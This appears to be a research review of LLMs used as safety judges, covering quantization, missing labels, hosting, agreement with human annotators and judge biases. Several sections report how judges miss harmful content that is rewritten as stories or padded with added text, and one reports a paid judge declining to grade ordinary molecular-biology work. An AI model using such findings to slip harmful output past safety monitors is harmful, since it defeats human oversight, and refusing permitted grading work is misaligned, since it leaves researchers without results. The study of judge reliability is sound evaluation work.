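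The evidence on 4 bits is less reassuring. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) quantized the models under test rather than the judge. At 8 bits, the harm labels changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall rates stayed within about a percentage point. At 4 bits, roughly twice as many labels changed. Quantizing a judge would probably change fewer labels, because a judge writes much less than a chat model.

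The quantization method can matter more than the number of bits. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), one method made 99.8% of Gemma 7B's answers invalid, while four others left almost all of them readable. A judge with that fault would produce almost no labels, which would be easy to notice.

### When there is no label

A local judge may reason until it reaches its token limit, return broken JSON, invent a label or refuse the task. Many scripts skip such items and average the rest. In one set of results in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026), only 38% of items had a readable rating, and the reported mean covers only those. This is marked in the paper's tables, but a reader who saw only the mean would not know that most items had been left out.

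Paid judges usually return readable output but are more likely to decline. In *BenchBench-Cloning*, Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Mythos 5.1 to grade 450 attempts at designing DNA constructs. It declined to grade 63 (14%) under its own safety policy, and the researchers left those out of their agreement figures. The tasks were ordinary molecular biology, so a judge might decline more often on a set of deliberately dangerous responses.

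Sometimes the request alone triggers the refusal. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) used Claude to score a small Brazilian model on a general test with six safety questions. Claude refused to score two of the six whatever the model had answered, and the published average covers only the other four without being marked as partial. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) points out that a provider's filter may also reject the input before it reaches the judge. Researchers should therefore log filter rejections separately from the judge's own refusals.

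Leaving these items out skews the results because judges tend to decline the most dangerous material rather than a random sample. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and that a paid judge declines 140 of the 1,000, the same 14% as in the biology study. Of those 140, 100 are harmful and 40 are harmless. To isolate the effect of leaving them out, assume that the judge labels the other 860 correctly.

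| Treatment of the 140 missing labels | Calculation | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 100 / 860 | 11.6% |
| Count them as harmless | 100 / 1,000 | 10.0% |
| Count them as harmful | 240 / 1,000 | 24.0% |
| Have people label them | 200 / 1,000 | 20.0% |

Dropping the missing items cuts the reported rate almost in half, even though the judge never gives a wrong label. It can also reverse a comparison between models. If a second model gives 150 harmful responses, all mild enough for the judge to label, its rate is 15%, so it looks more dangerous than the first model even though it gave fewer harmful responses (150 against 200).

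Dropping unlabeled responses can also make the harmful rate too high. If a local judge fails to label 140 responses that are all harmless, perhaps because they are long and rambling, dropping them raises the rate to 200 / 860, or 23.3%.

Some papers, including *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), keep unlabelled items in the total. Each missing label then counts as harmless, so the reported rate is a minimum. Also reporting the maximum, 24% in the example, shows how much the missing labels could change the rate.

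When a judge leaves only a few items unlabelled, having people label them is better than dropping them. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compared refusals in English and Somali, and its Claude judge declined to label 34 of 800 items. A native speaker among the authors labelled 14 of these as refusals, three as compliance and 17 as unclear. Twenty-two of the 34 were in Somali, so dropping them all would have removed more Somali than English evidence from the comparison.

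### Why a version name is not enough

The name "Phi-4 14B" identifies a set of weights but none of the settings that can change a label. Researchers who run the model locally can at least record those settings, but many don't. Pape and colleagues examined 2,257 papers that ran models locally but released no code, and found that only 36% named the engine used to run the model.

It is harder to know exactly what produced a label when an open-weight model is hosted. Several companies may serve the same model at different precisions and with different software, and by default a routing service such as OpenRouter sends each request to whichever company is available. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* describes a study that names the judge's version but accepts this routing as having fixed only the judge's name. Half the labels could come from a 16-bit copy and half from a 4-bit copy, and the data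 would not show which were which. Higton, Tucker and Barrie, in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, tested this by classifying sentences from British party manifestos through OpenRouter. They concluded that open weights and a temperature of zero were not enough to make the labels reproducible.

The same model can behave quite differently on different hosts. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) ran one DeepSeek model as an agent through two hosts, 50 times on each. The model missed 61% of the planted test items on Baidu's servers and 42% on Novita's. With so few runs, chance could explain part of the gap, and judging is a simpler task than working as an agent. Still, a difference half that size would matter in a study of harmful-response rates.

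A researcher who has to use a host can choose one provider, turn off automatic fallback to others and save the provider's name with every label. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* did this, and discarded and repeated any request that went to another provider. Even then, some hosts don't disclose the precision at which they run a model, and any host can change its software at any time. For both paid cloud judges and hosted models, Pape and colleagues recommend recording the date, repeating important measurements and treating the results as specific to that time.

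## How well local judges match people and paid judges

After fixing a local judge's settings, a researcher can test its labels in three ways: by comparing them with human reference labels, by comparing them with a paid cloud judge's labels, or by swapping the judge and checking whether the study reaches the same conclusion. Only the comparison with human labels is direct evidence of validity. Agreement with a paid judge shows that the local judge can replace it, but the local judge may also repeat its mistakes. If the conclusion stays the same with a different judge, the study may not need very accurate labels, though both judges could be wrong in the same direction.

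A local judge can do well on one measure of agreement and poorly on another. Suppose a paid judge misses a third of the responses that help with fraud, and a local judge catches them all. The local judge would agree with people but often disagree with the paid judge, though both judges might still rank the same model as the most dangerous.

### Paid judges make mistakes too

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used GPT-4o-mini to label every response in a study of safety training. To check its labels, two of them labelled 200 responses as safe or unsafe without seeing the machine labels or which model had written each response, then settled their disagreements. They compared four judges' labels with the agreed human labels.

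| Judge | Agreement with people | Errors in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0% | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 18 |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 84.5% | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.0% | 36 |

Llama Guard 2, the only open-weight model of the four, made five fewer errors than Claude Sonnet 5. The difference is too small to rank them, but it shows that a strong paid model isn't necessarily a better judge than an old local one.

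In 13 of its 14 errors, GPT-4o-mini passed as safe a response that people had labelled unsafe. If a researcher had used GPT-4o-mini as the reference, a local judge that correctly flagged those 13 responses would have lost 6.5 percentage points of agreement.

The 93% agreement also depends on how Kumar and colleagues drew the sample. They took 100 responses that GPT-4o-mini had flagged, of which 99 were unsafe, and 100 that it had passed, of which 87 were safe. If it flagged only a tenth of the responses in a set, the same error rates would give about 88% agreement (0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 87%).

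### People disagree about harm

Human labels also have limits. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had 17 pairs of students rate three small models' responses to about 1,000 prompts on a scale from 0 (not harmful) to 3 (the most harmful of the three). Two of the researchers, acting as experts, and three large models rated the responses to 85 of the prompts. The scores below measure how similar two sets of rankings are, from 0 to 1.

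| | Similarity to students | Similarity to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Students | – | 0.66 |

Claude's agreement with the students was 0.67, about the same as the experts' agreement with them. Agreement between people is therefore a practical upper limit for a judge, and a judge's score is hard to interpret without it. A researcher who saw only Claude's score might reject it as a judge, even though a second group of people would have scored no higher. Errors in the reference labels also limit scores. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge will score only 95%.

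Llama, the open-weight model in the comparison, differed most from both groups of people. All three models also found less harm than the students. The gap was smallest for responses from a model called MPT, where the students labelled 61% harmful and Claude labelled 56% harmful.

These models date from 2024. The criteria included vulgar language and social bias, on which people probably disagree more than they do about bomb instructions, so the ceiling on agreement should be higher for a narrow definition of harm. Estimating that ceiling requires more than one annotator.

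### Thirty-seven models against one annotator

Biskupski and Kleber made the widest comparison of local judges with human labels, though all the labels came from one person. They started with 30 open-weight models, from under 200 million to 70 billion parameters, and seven paid ones. They excluded seven models because fewer than 90% of their outputs contained readable JSON, then required an F1 score of at least 0.85 for small models and more than 0.9 for larger ones. They also removed some models for other reasons, such as Phi-4 14B for being slow. Twelve remained, eight of them open-weight: Qwen2.5 in three sizes (7B, 14B and 32B), Gemma 2 9B, Mistral NeMo 12B, Mistral Small 24B, QwQ 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

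Each model was run with five prompts. Two were short and differed only in whether the verdict came before or after the explanation. A third added detailed rules, and a fourth added both rules and worked examples. The last told the judge to write its own answer to the user's question before grading the response. Asking for the verdict first gave slightly worse results, especially with small models. Making the judge write its own answer took more compute and gave less consistent results.

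GPT-4o reached its F1 of 0.96 with the prompt that included worked examples, which also suited the open-weight models with 32 billion parameters or more. Most smaller models did better with less guidance, so a short prompt is a better starting point for an 8B judge. Nearly every judge did worse when asked to review its own verdict.

The items were fairly easy, and many had nothing to do with dangerous help:

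| Dataset | Items |
|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour | 113 |
| Illegal activity | 86 |
| Harm to a brand | 75 |
| Truthfulness | 68 |
| Personal information | 58 |
| Malicious code or text | 50 |
| Similarity of two statements | 50 |
| Jailbreak attacks | 34 |

The F1 of 0.96 is an average over all eight. The harmful-behaviour items came from public sets of direct harmful questions, and a single model, Dolphin 3, wrote all the responses. With 113 items, a judge that gets 95% right has a margin of error of about four points, so this subset is too small to tell good judges apart.

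Biskupski and Kleber also balanced the data so that about half the items were positive, which raises F1. A judge with 96% recall and 96% specificity has an F1 of 0.96 on such a set. If only 5% of responses are harmful, the same judge's precision falls to 56% and its F1 to 0.71.

On the jailbreak items, when the prompt included worked examples, only 74% to 85% of outputs from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer had the right format. The paid models followed the format reliably. These failures barely affect the headline scores because the average weights each dataset by its usable outputs. The comparison therefore overstates how well local judges perform on the items most like a real safety study.

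All of the guard models did worse on average than Qwen2.5 7B, but IBM's Granite 3 Guardian beat it in four of the six categories of undesired content. A guard model can still be the better local judge when the study's definition of harm matches the one it was trained on.

### Gemma 3 against Claude Sonnet 4

Far more data compare local judges with paid judges than with people, because no one has to read the responses. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined whether compressing a model can make it less safe while its general quality looks fine. The main judge was Gemma 3 12B, which ran on a laptop with 12 gigabytes of graphics memory. Claude Sonnet 4 then relabelled 11,470 of the items for about $25.

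The two judges gave the same label to 89.9% of the items, with a reported kappa of 0.873. Agreement varied a lot by task. The last column shows the highest kappa possible at each level of agreement with only two labels.

| Task | What the judge decides | Agreement | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | Biased or unbiased | 98.0% | 0.96 |
| AdvBench (plain harmful requests) | Refused or complied | 91.1% | 0.82 |
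| Jailbreak prompts | Refused or complied | 86.1% | 0.73 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Truthful or untruthful | 73.8% | 0.51 |

The overall kappa of 0.873 is higher than three of these limits, probably because Kadadekar pooled the labels from all four tasks. Agreement of 89.9% gives that kappa only if chance agreement is about 0.2, but chance agreement can't be much below 0.5 for two judges who agree this often on a two-label task. Pooling lowers chance agreement because neither judge would ever answer "biased" to a question about refusal, so the kappa is higher partly because both judges know which question they are answering. For a harmfulness study, the useful figures are the 91.1% and 86.1%.

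Most of the disagreements were about what counts as a refusal. Claude was stricter about responses that wrap harmful content in disclaimers. The judges labeled about 1,160 items differently, and without human labels there is no way to tell which judge was right more often. Gemma 3 was still a reasonable and nearly free replacement for Claude on plain harmful requests.

### Three paid judges and one psychologist

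Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, compared local judges, paid judges and a person on the same material. They studied psychological safety, which includes how a chatbot handles a crisis, whether it encourages dependence and whether its advice is safe. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each wrote 1,000 messages in scripted conversations. Three paid judges scored every message from 0 to 5 on six scales and marked whether the user was in crisis. A psychologist scored 173 of the messages that all three judges had fully scored.

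The paid judges differed most in how often they found a failure, meaning a score below a fixed threshold:

| Share of relevant messages scored as failures | gpt-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis handling | 26.7% | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| Encouraging dependence | 28.6% | 19.5% | 5.4% |
| Unsafe advice | 4.1% | 15.3% | 1.5% |

Gemini was also more lenient than the psychologist, scoring crisis handling 1.89 points higher on average, though this is based on about 11 messages. In one conversation, a user had the means of self-harm at hand, and the chatbot was warm but didn't offer resources or involve a parent who was present. Gemini gave the chatbot full marks for crisis handling and empathy.

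Claude, by contrast, marked too many messages as crises. The psychologist saw a crisis in about 12 of the 173 messages. Claude missed two of these and marked 15 others, while gpt-5.4-mini missed three and marked five others. All three paid judges tended to score warm but empty replies as empathetic, and the empathy scores from gpt-5.4-mini and Gemini had almost no agreement with the psychologist's.

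Keeman and Keeman also report that Gemini favoured its own family. It gave Google's messages an average of 4.14, and the other two judges gave them 3.16, a difference of 0.99 before rounding. But Gemini was generous to everyone. The reported averages are enough to work out what each judge gave Google's messages and everyone else's:

| Judge | Google's messages | OpenAI's and Anthropic's messages | Gap |
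|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-mini | 3.64 | 4.26 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.68 | 4.17 | 1.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.14 | 4.77 | 0.63 |

Gemini scored about half a point higher than gpt-5.4-mini on both groups of messages, so compared with that judge it didn't favour Google's messages. Most of the +0.99 comes from Gemini's general leniency and from Claude's unusually low scores for Google's messages. The leniency is a fault in a safety judge, but these data are weak evidence of self-preference.

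The study's human evidence is limited. The psychologist works for the same lab and helped design the scoring, and he told the researchers he tends to be lenient about medical advice and about dependence during a crisis. Keeman and Keeman disclose all this and call their results directional until a study with more raters is finished.

### Seven open models, six failures

Keeman and Keeman gave the same psychological-safety prompt to seven open-weight models. Three often failed to produce readable output. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 22% of items, Mistral NeMo on 47% and Gemma 2 9B on 56%. Yet Mistral NeMo and Gemma 2 9B were among the eight open-weight models that passed Biskupski and Kleber's tests. The difference may come from the task. Keeman and Keeman's prompt is about 5,000 tokens long and requires seven separate judgments, and a model that can handle a short yes-or-no prompt may not be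 able to follow a long scoring guide.

Phi-4, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B gave almost everything a 4 or 5 and found between 0% and 2% of the failures. A study that used one of them as a judge would have reported that the chatbots were almost perfectly safe, with no visible errors in the judge's output to reveal the problem.

The exception was Gemma 4 26B, which activates only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token and so runs faster than its size suggests. It used the low end of the scale, and its overall scores ranked the messages much as the paid judges' average did (a rank correlation of 0.82), but it found only 31% of the failures. The paid judges' average also determined what counted as a failure in this test, and Keeman and Keeman themselves consider that average unsafe because it includes Gemini's lenient scores. The screening therefore shows which open models behave like the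 paid judges, but is weaker evidence of which models are right.

### What fine-tuning changed

The researchers then trained Gemma 4 to be a better judge, using a corrected set of scores. To make these scores, they compared the paid judges with the psychologist and weighted each judge differently on each scale. For empathy, Claude's score counted for 60% and Gemini's for 15%. Training on about 2,767 examples took under five hours on one Nvidia A100 GPU.

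The researchers needed three attempts to train the model. The first version found more failures but left out the crisis field, which came last in the record, on nearly every item. Moving the field fixed the omission. The researchers had also tripled the number of failing examples because failures were rare. Most of those examples involved bad advice or dependence, so the model learned to mark both down indiscriminately. In the final version, they repeated only examples of the rarer kinds of failure.

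| Agreement with the corrected scores | Gemma 4 26B | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (intraclass correlation) | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Crisis flag (kappa) | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Empathy (intraclass correlation) | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Dependence (intraclass correlation) | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Advice (intraclass correlation) | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Share of failures found | 22% | 49% |

The intraclass correlation is 1 when two sets of scores are identical, and it falls when one judge is consistently more lenient. The fine-tuned model, aipsy-judge-1.0, caught 92% of the crises in the corrected scores. Most of the 335 failures it missed involved dependence, but 34 involved crisis handling.

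These gains are probably smaller on new data, because the table covers all 3,000 messages and the training examples came from the same pool. Only the psychologist's 173 messages were held out. Those would have been the fairest test, but the paper doesn't report how well the fine-tuned model agreed with the psychologist. The results show that a local model can learn to imitate a chosen mixture of paid judges. Keeman and Keeman say that it grades more faithfully than any single paid judge "by construction", but this follows from how they built the target and adds little evidence about accuracy.

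When the finished judge was quantized to 4 bits, about 16% of its outputs stopped in the middle of the JSON record. At 8 bits, 99.7% were clean. The original Gemma 4 had worked at 4 bits, so researchers who fine-tune a judge need to test the quantized version again. The 8-bit version is about 27 gigabytes and runs on a Mac with 48 gigabytes of memory.

### Are lenient judges unable or unwilling?

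Keeman and Keeman argue that open models fail as judges because they give high marks to responses whose faults they could recognise. They attribute this to ordinary chat training, which makes a model agreeable, whereas the big labs train their models to grade critically. A lenient judge is easy to fix, since a researcher could lower the threshold for flagging a response or fine-tune the model on a modest number of examples.

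A judge that is merely lenient should still give worse responses lower scores. Qwen3 14B's overall scores had a rank correlation of only 0.01 with those of the paid judges, which looks like a lack of ability. Leniency could still explain this result, because a judge that gives nearly every response the same score produces so many ties that any ordering disappears. The probabilities behind each score could show whether Qwen3 can tell good responses from bad ones. For example, it might put a 10% chance on a low score for bad responses and 1% for good ones, but give both the same written score.

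Some guard models show this pattern. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on cases that either followed or broke a regulation. It measured ranking with AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a random violation as worse than a random acceptable case (0.5 is guessing). It also measured F1 at each judge's default threshold and again after resetting the threshold with ten labelled pairs.

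| Judge | AUROC | F1, default threshold | F1, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.908 | 0.158 | 0.804 |
| General 8B model with a judge prompt | 0.901 | 0.831 | 0.817 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.875 | 0.124 | 0.715 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.749 | 0.265 | 0.580 |

Qwen3Guard ranks the cases slightly better than the general model, although it looks useless at its default threshold. Ten pairs of examples were enough to recover most of its performance. The ranking may not reflect much understanding, though, because a model that only counted words reached 0.896 on the same data, and removing or swapping the regulation did not change the guards' accuracy.

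The other evidence for the disposition claim is weaker. Keeman and Keeman infer that size isn't the cause because Qwen3 8B and 14B failed in the same way, but both are small and the one model that succeeded was larger. Three of the six failures were mainly about output format. The only model they fine-tuned was Gemma 4, which could already tell good responses from bad ones. Fine-tuning Qwen3 14B on the same examples would be a better test, especially if a few dozen were enough to fix the failure, since that is too few to teach a model much about psychology. For now, the claim fits some guard models but is unproven for the general models it was meant to explain.

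### When a conclusion survives a change of judge

Many studies only need to know which of two models is more dangerous. If a judge has the same recall and specificity on both models' responses, its errors shrink the difference but don't reverse it:

measured difference = (recall + specificity − 1) × true difference

If a judge has 80% recall and 90% specificity on two models' responses, a true difference of 20 points between their rates of harmful output appears as 14 points. A second judge with different error rates would show a difference of another size but in the same direction. The direction is no longer guaranteed if a judge's errors depend on which model wrote the response. For example, the first judge would flag 24% of responses from a model whose true rate is 20%. If its recall is 90% and its specificity 85% on a second model with a true rate of 15%, it would flag 26% of that model's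 responses and put the two models in the wrong order.

All three paid judges, including Gemini, scored the messages from Google's model below the other developers' messages, but the size of the gap varied. It was about 0.6 points for two of the judges and 1.5 for Claude. A paper could safely report that Google's model came last under these judges, but not by how much.

Kadadekar's main conclusion also held with Claude's labels. The study identified ten compressed models whose quality held up while their refusal rates fell by at least 10 points, and all ten stayed in that category. Five of the drops were larger than 20 points, and the other five were within six points of the 10-point cutoff. The test may be weaker than it sounds, because the main refusal figures seem to come from a keyword check and not from Gemma 3. The largest drop among models compressed with a method called GPTQ was 68.2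 points by the main measure, but no GPTQ model's refusal rate changed by more than 51.4 points in Gemma's labels. For one model, the keyword check and Gemma gave refusal rates 65 points apart, so the two measures are not interchangeable, even if they support the same warning about compression.

Judge errors matter more when the measured effect is small. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, used a local guard model, Qwen3Guard 4B, to count harmful answers under five kinds of attack, most with 50 prompts each. Their defence cut the average count from 36.6 to 2.2 for a Mistral model, a difference that only a very inaccurate judge could produce by mistake. For Llama 3 8B the count fell from 3.4 to 2.4, so changing one label per attack could erase the improvement.

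A judge that misses harm can make the gap between two methods look smaller or larger than it is. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini judged an average of 23.5% of responses harmful after standard safety training and 9.9% after their new method, a gap of 13.6 points. They argue that the true gap is probably larger, because a judge that misses harm will miss more of it when there are more harmful responses. That holds if GPT-4o-mini catches the same share of harmful responses under both methods. For example, if it caught 88% under both and raised no false alarms, the true gap would be 15.5 points.

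The paper's check supports a different calculation equally well. In the sample, 13% of the responses that GPT-4o-mini passed were harmful. If that share is the same under both methods, the true harmful-response rates are about 22% for the new method and 33% for the other, and the gap shrinks to 11.7 points. The new method's rate would then be more than twice the published figure. The real correction is probably smaller, because the 13% includes models with no safety training, whose passed responses may be harmful more often. Having people label a separate sample for each training method would show which calculation is closer.

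## How judge accuracy changes with the responses being judged

A judge's recall and specificity depend on the responses it judges. A judge tested on one model's ordinary answers may do worse on another model's answers or on answers to adversarial requests. Machine-learning researchers call this distribution shift, which means that the data a system processes in use differ from the data used to test it.

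Suppose two models each give harmful responses 10% of the time, and a judge catches 90% of those from either model. The judge passes 95% of the first model's harmless responses but only 85% of the second's, perhaps because the second model explains the danger at length when it refuses. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula for the rate the judge will report:

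reported rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful responses flagged | 0.90 × 10% = 9% | 0.90 × 10% = 9% |
| Harmless responses flagged | 0.05 × 90% = 4.5% | 0.15 × 90% = 13.5% |
| Reported rate | 13.5% | 22.5% |

The second model looks much more dangerous, although the two are equally safe. Judging more responses would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer.

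### Errors that differ by judged model

*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, compared two judges with human labels on responses from five models. The counts below are calculated from the paper's agreement, kappas and false positive rates, which are consistent with a sample of 149 responses per model.

| Model that answered | Harmless responses flagged by Llama Guard | Harmful responses caught by the GPT judge |
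|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B | 9 of 15 | 5 of 134 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 of 9 | 13 of 140 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 41 | 28 of 108 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 of 45 | 93 of 104 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 of 11 | 127 of 138 |

Llama Guard flagged 9 of 15 harmless responses from the DeepSeek model and 1 of 41 from Llama 3.1. The numbers are small, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The GPT judge's recall ranged from 4% to 92%, which is harder to believe. In the benchmark's main results, GPT-4o-mini flagged 27% of the DeepSeek model's responses. In the human check, where the paper names the judge as GPT-4.1-mini, the flag rate was about 3%. The two judges may differ that much, or something may have gone wrong in one of the runs. Llama Guard's flag rates in the check are close to those in the main results for most of the models, so its figures are safer to rely on.

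Even with newer judges, the choice of judge would determine whether a researcher called the DeepSeek model or Gemini more dangerous. Qwen3Guard 8B flagged more of the DeepSeek model's responses than Gemini's (73.5% versus 54.7%), while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b flagged more of Gemini's than the DeepSeek model's (58.6% versus 43.9%).

The accuracy of commercial judge models also varies with the model being judged. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026), GPT-4o gave GPT-5's answers higher safety scores than people did, but gave the open models' answers lower ones. Gemini 3 scored every model higher than people did, by 0.36 to 1.08 points.

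The judged model can also change because its developer releases a new version. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, kept the judges fixed and compared successive versions of coding agents, whose fixes could be checked by running the software's tests. The more capable the agent, the more often the judges accepted a fix that had failed. On a separate set of customer-service tasks, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that did not affect success. Using the judge's measured errors on the old version to correct the new version's score raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. None of these tasks involved harm, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but a safety team comparing a model before and after an update also assumes that the judge's errors stay the same between versions, which was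 not true here.

Some studies flip judge labels at random to test whether judge errors could change their conclusions. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) did this 1,000 times, and the ranking of models hardly changed. However, random flips affect every model in much the same way, so the two models in the worked example would also have passed this test. *XL-SafetyBench* acknowledges that the test doesn't rule out systematic bias.

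### The same content in another style

Models differ in style as well as in how harmful their responses are, and style alone can change a judge's label. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 human-labelled responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A human annotator labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the original labels and matched those labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had left the harm intact.

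| Judge | Accuracy on the originals | Harm missed in the originals | Harm missed in the stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 93% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 92% | 4% | 2% |
| HarmBench classifier (Llama 2 13B) | 83% | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70% | 50% | 70% |

Bulleted lists made all four judges slightly more accurate. Each missed-harm percentage is based on 50 responses, so WildGuard's increase on stories is only five responses, but the HarmBench classifier missed 12 more stories than originals. The HarmBench classifier also raised fewer false alarms on stories (14% of harmless responses, down from 22%). At a true harm rate of 20%, the formula above gives this classifier a reported rate of 35% for the originals and 24% for the stories. A model that often answers in stories would therefore look safer than one that gives the same help in plain prose.

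Eiras and colleagues also tried to mislead the judges by adding text to the responses while leaving the harmful content in place. WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original responses, but it missed every harmful response under two of the three versions of this attack. The HarmBench classifier missed at most 24%, although strengthening one version raised that to 94%.

An apology can also mislead a judge. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 judges to pick the safer of two answers or declare a tie. The judges came from five families (Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral), with at least one larger and one smaller model from each. In one test, the correct verdict was always a tie because the two answers had the same content, except that one began with an apology and a refusal.

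GPT-4 Turbo nearly always chose the answer with the apology, whose win rate exceeded its loss rate by 97 percentage points. The figure was 83 for GPT-4o and 66 for Llama 3 70B. Command R favored the answer without the apology, at −49, and Command R Plus was close to zero. Both researchers work for Cohere, which makes the Command models. Adding a polite closing line, a fake source or extra words usually affected the judges' choices much less.

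The effect was smaller when the judges compared answers from two different models, which is closer to how people use judges. Adding an apology to one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 points. Swapping the order of the answers had a larger effect, up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku. Answer order can't affect a harmfulness judge that reads one response at a time. Such a judge does see responses that apologise and then comply, but the experiment can't show how often an apology would change a yes-or-no label.

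Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also reran the judges at temperature 0. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes, Llama 3 70B 4.2% and GPT-4o 3.1%, while Mistral's 8x7B model changed none. The changes mostly cancelled out, so no win rate moved by more than a percentage point. An apology has a much larger effect, which rerunning the judge would never reveal.

Larger models usually agreed with people more often than smaller ones from the same family (71% against 66% for Llama 3), but they weren't consistently harder to mislead: the order of the answers affected Llama 3 70B more than Llama 3 8B. Overall agreement ranged from 62% to 71%, and no single judge reached 60% on self-harm. These figures are lower than those for harmfulness judges partly because the judges had three options, and partly because choosing the safer of two similar answers can be hard for people too.

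The researchers then combined the judges into three panels that decided by majority vote. One had the larger models, one had the smaller models, and the third had Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, chosen partly because they had opposite biases. The third panel was the hardest to mislead, though apologies and answer order still affected it. It agreed with people 70% of the time, about the same as the best single judge. Choosing judges with opposite biases requires knowing those biases beforehand, and the biases measured here are those of models from 2023 and 2024.

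### WildGuard on adversarial prompts

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed human check of a local judge on adversarial prompts. The researchers trained 150 small models and used WildGuard to label which responses were refusals. Two of the researchers then labelled samples themselves, without seeing WildGuard's labels or which model had answered.

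Their first audit covered 1,200 responses to plain harmful, harmless and adversarial prompts. They oversampled responses on which WildGuard and Qwen3Guard disagreed, then weighted the results to correct for this. WildGuard was right 88% of the time overall. On the two sources of adversarial prompts, it caught over 90% of the responses that complied, but its precision was only 0.58 and 0.60, so about four in ten of the responses it counted as successful jailbreaks were refusals or incoherent text.

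A second audit used 400 responses to adversarial prompts, drawn from all 150 models. WildGuard's recall was 0.98 and its precision was 0.53. It classified 55% of the responses as compliant, compared with 30% for the annotators. Correcting for these false positives lowered the models' estimated average compliance rate from 52.8% to 27.8%.

Some of WildGuard's errors are open to dispute. The annotators agreed on refusals at a kappa of 0.77, and when one labeled a response "refusal" and the other "harmless compliance", the same annotator nearly always chose "refusal". Resolving more of these disagreements in the other annotator's favor would raise WildGuard's precision, but probably not enough to close a gap of 25 points.

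WildGuard looks much better in other tests. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), which proposes a defence against jailbreaks, compared WildGuard's judgments with one human annotator's on 540 responses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared WildGuard's judgments with three annotators' on responses to XSTest, a set of 450 plain prompts, some of which are harmless questions that sound dangerous.

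| Responses judged | WildGuard's accuracy |
|---|---|
| *AttentionSwitch*, harmful and harmless prompts | 97.2% |
| XSTest, only responses on which the annotators agreed | 96.3% |
| Eiras and colleagues, original responses | 93% |
| XSTest, all responses | 89.5% |
| Chang and colleagues, first audit, all prompts | 88.0% |
| Chang and colleagues, first audit, adversarial prompts | 84% |
| Chang and colleagues, second audit, adversarial prompts | 80.4% |

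The two XSTest rows draw on the same set of responses, but one excludes those the annotators disagreed on, which raises accuracy by almost seven points. The result in the last row is also weaker than it looks, because a judge that labelled every response a refusal would have scored about 70%. The annotators counted only 30% of those responses as compliance.

Adversarial prompts are probably not the whole explanation, because WildGuard also agreed with the annotator on 96.1% of the harmful prompts in *AttentionSwitch*. Chang and colleagues' models had only a billion parameters. Models that small may switch between refusing and complying, or become incoherent, which may make their answers harder to label than a larger model's. *AnchorRep* (2026) found similar weaknesses in the HarmBench classifier, which labelled 28% of refusals and 13% of garbled outputs as successful jailbreaks.

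Chang and colleagues also labelled about 290 responses from each of four models that differed only in their random seeds. Two of the models had the same compliance rate according to WildGuard, 49.3%, but the annotators' labels put the rates at 26.7% and 33.9%. Chance could explain much of that difference. A formal test on the 150 models found no evidence that precision depended on the models' training data, but it used only about 16 responses per dataset and could easily have missed a real difference.

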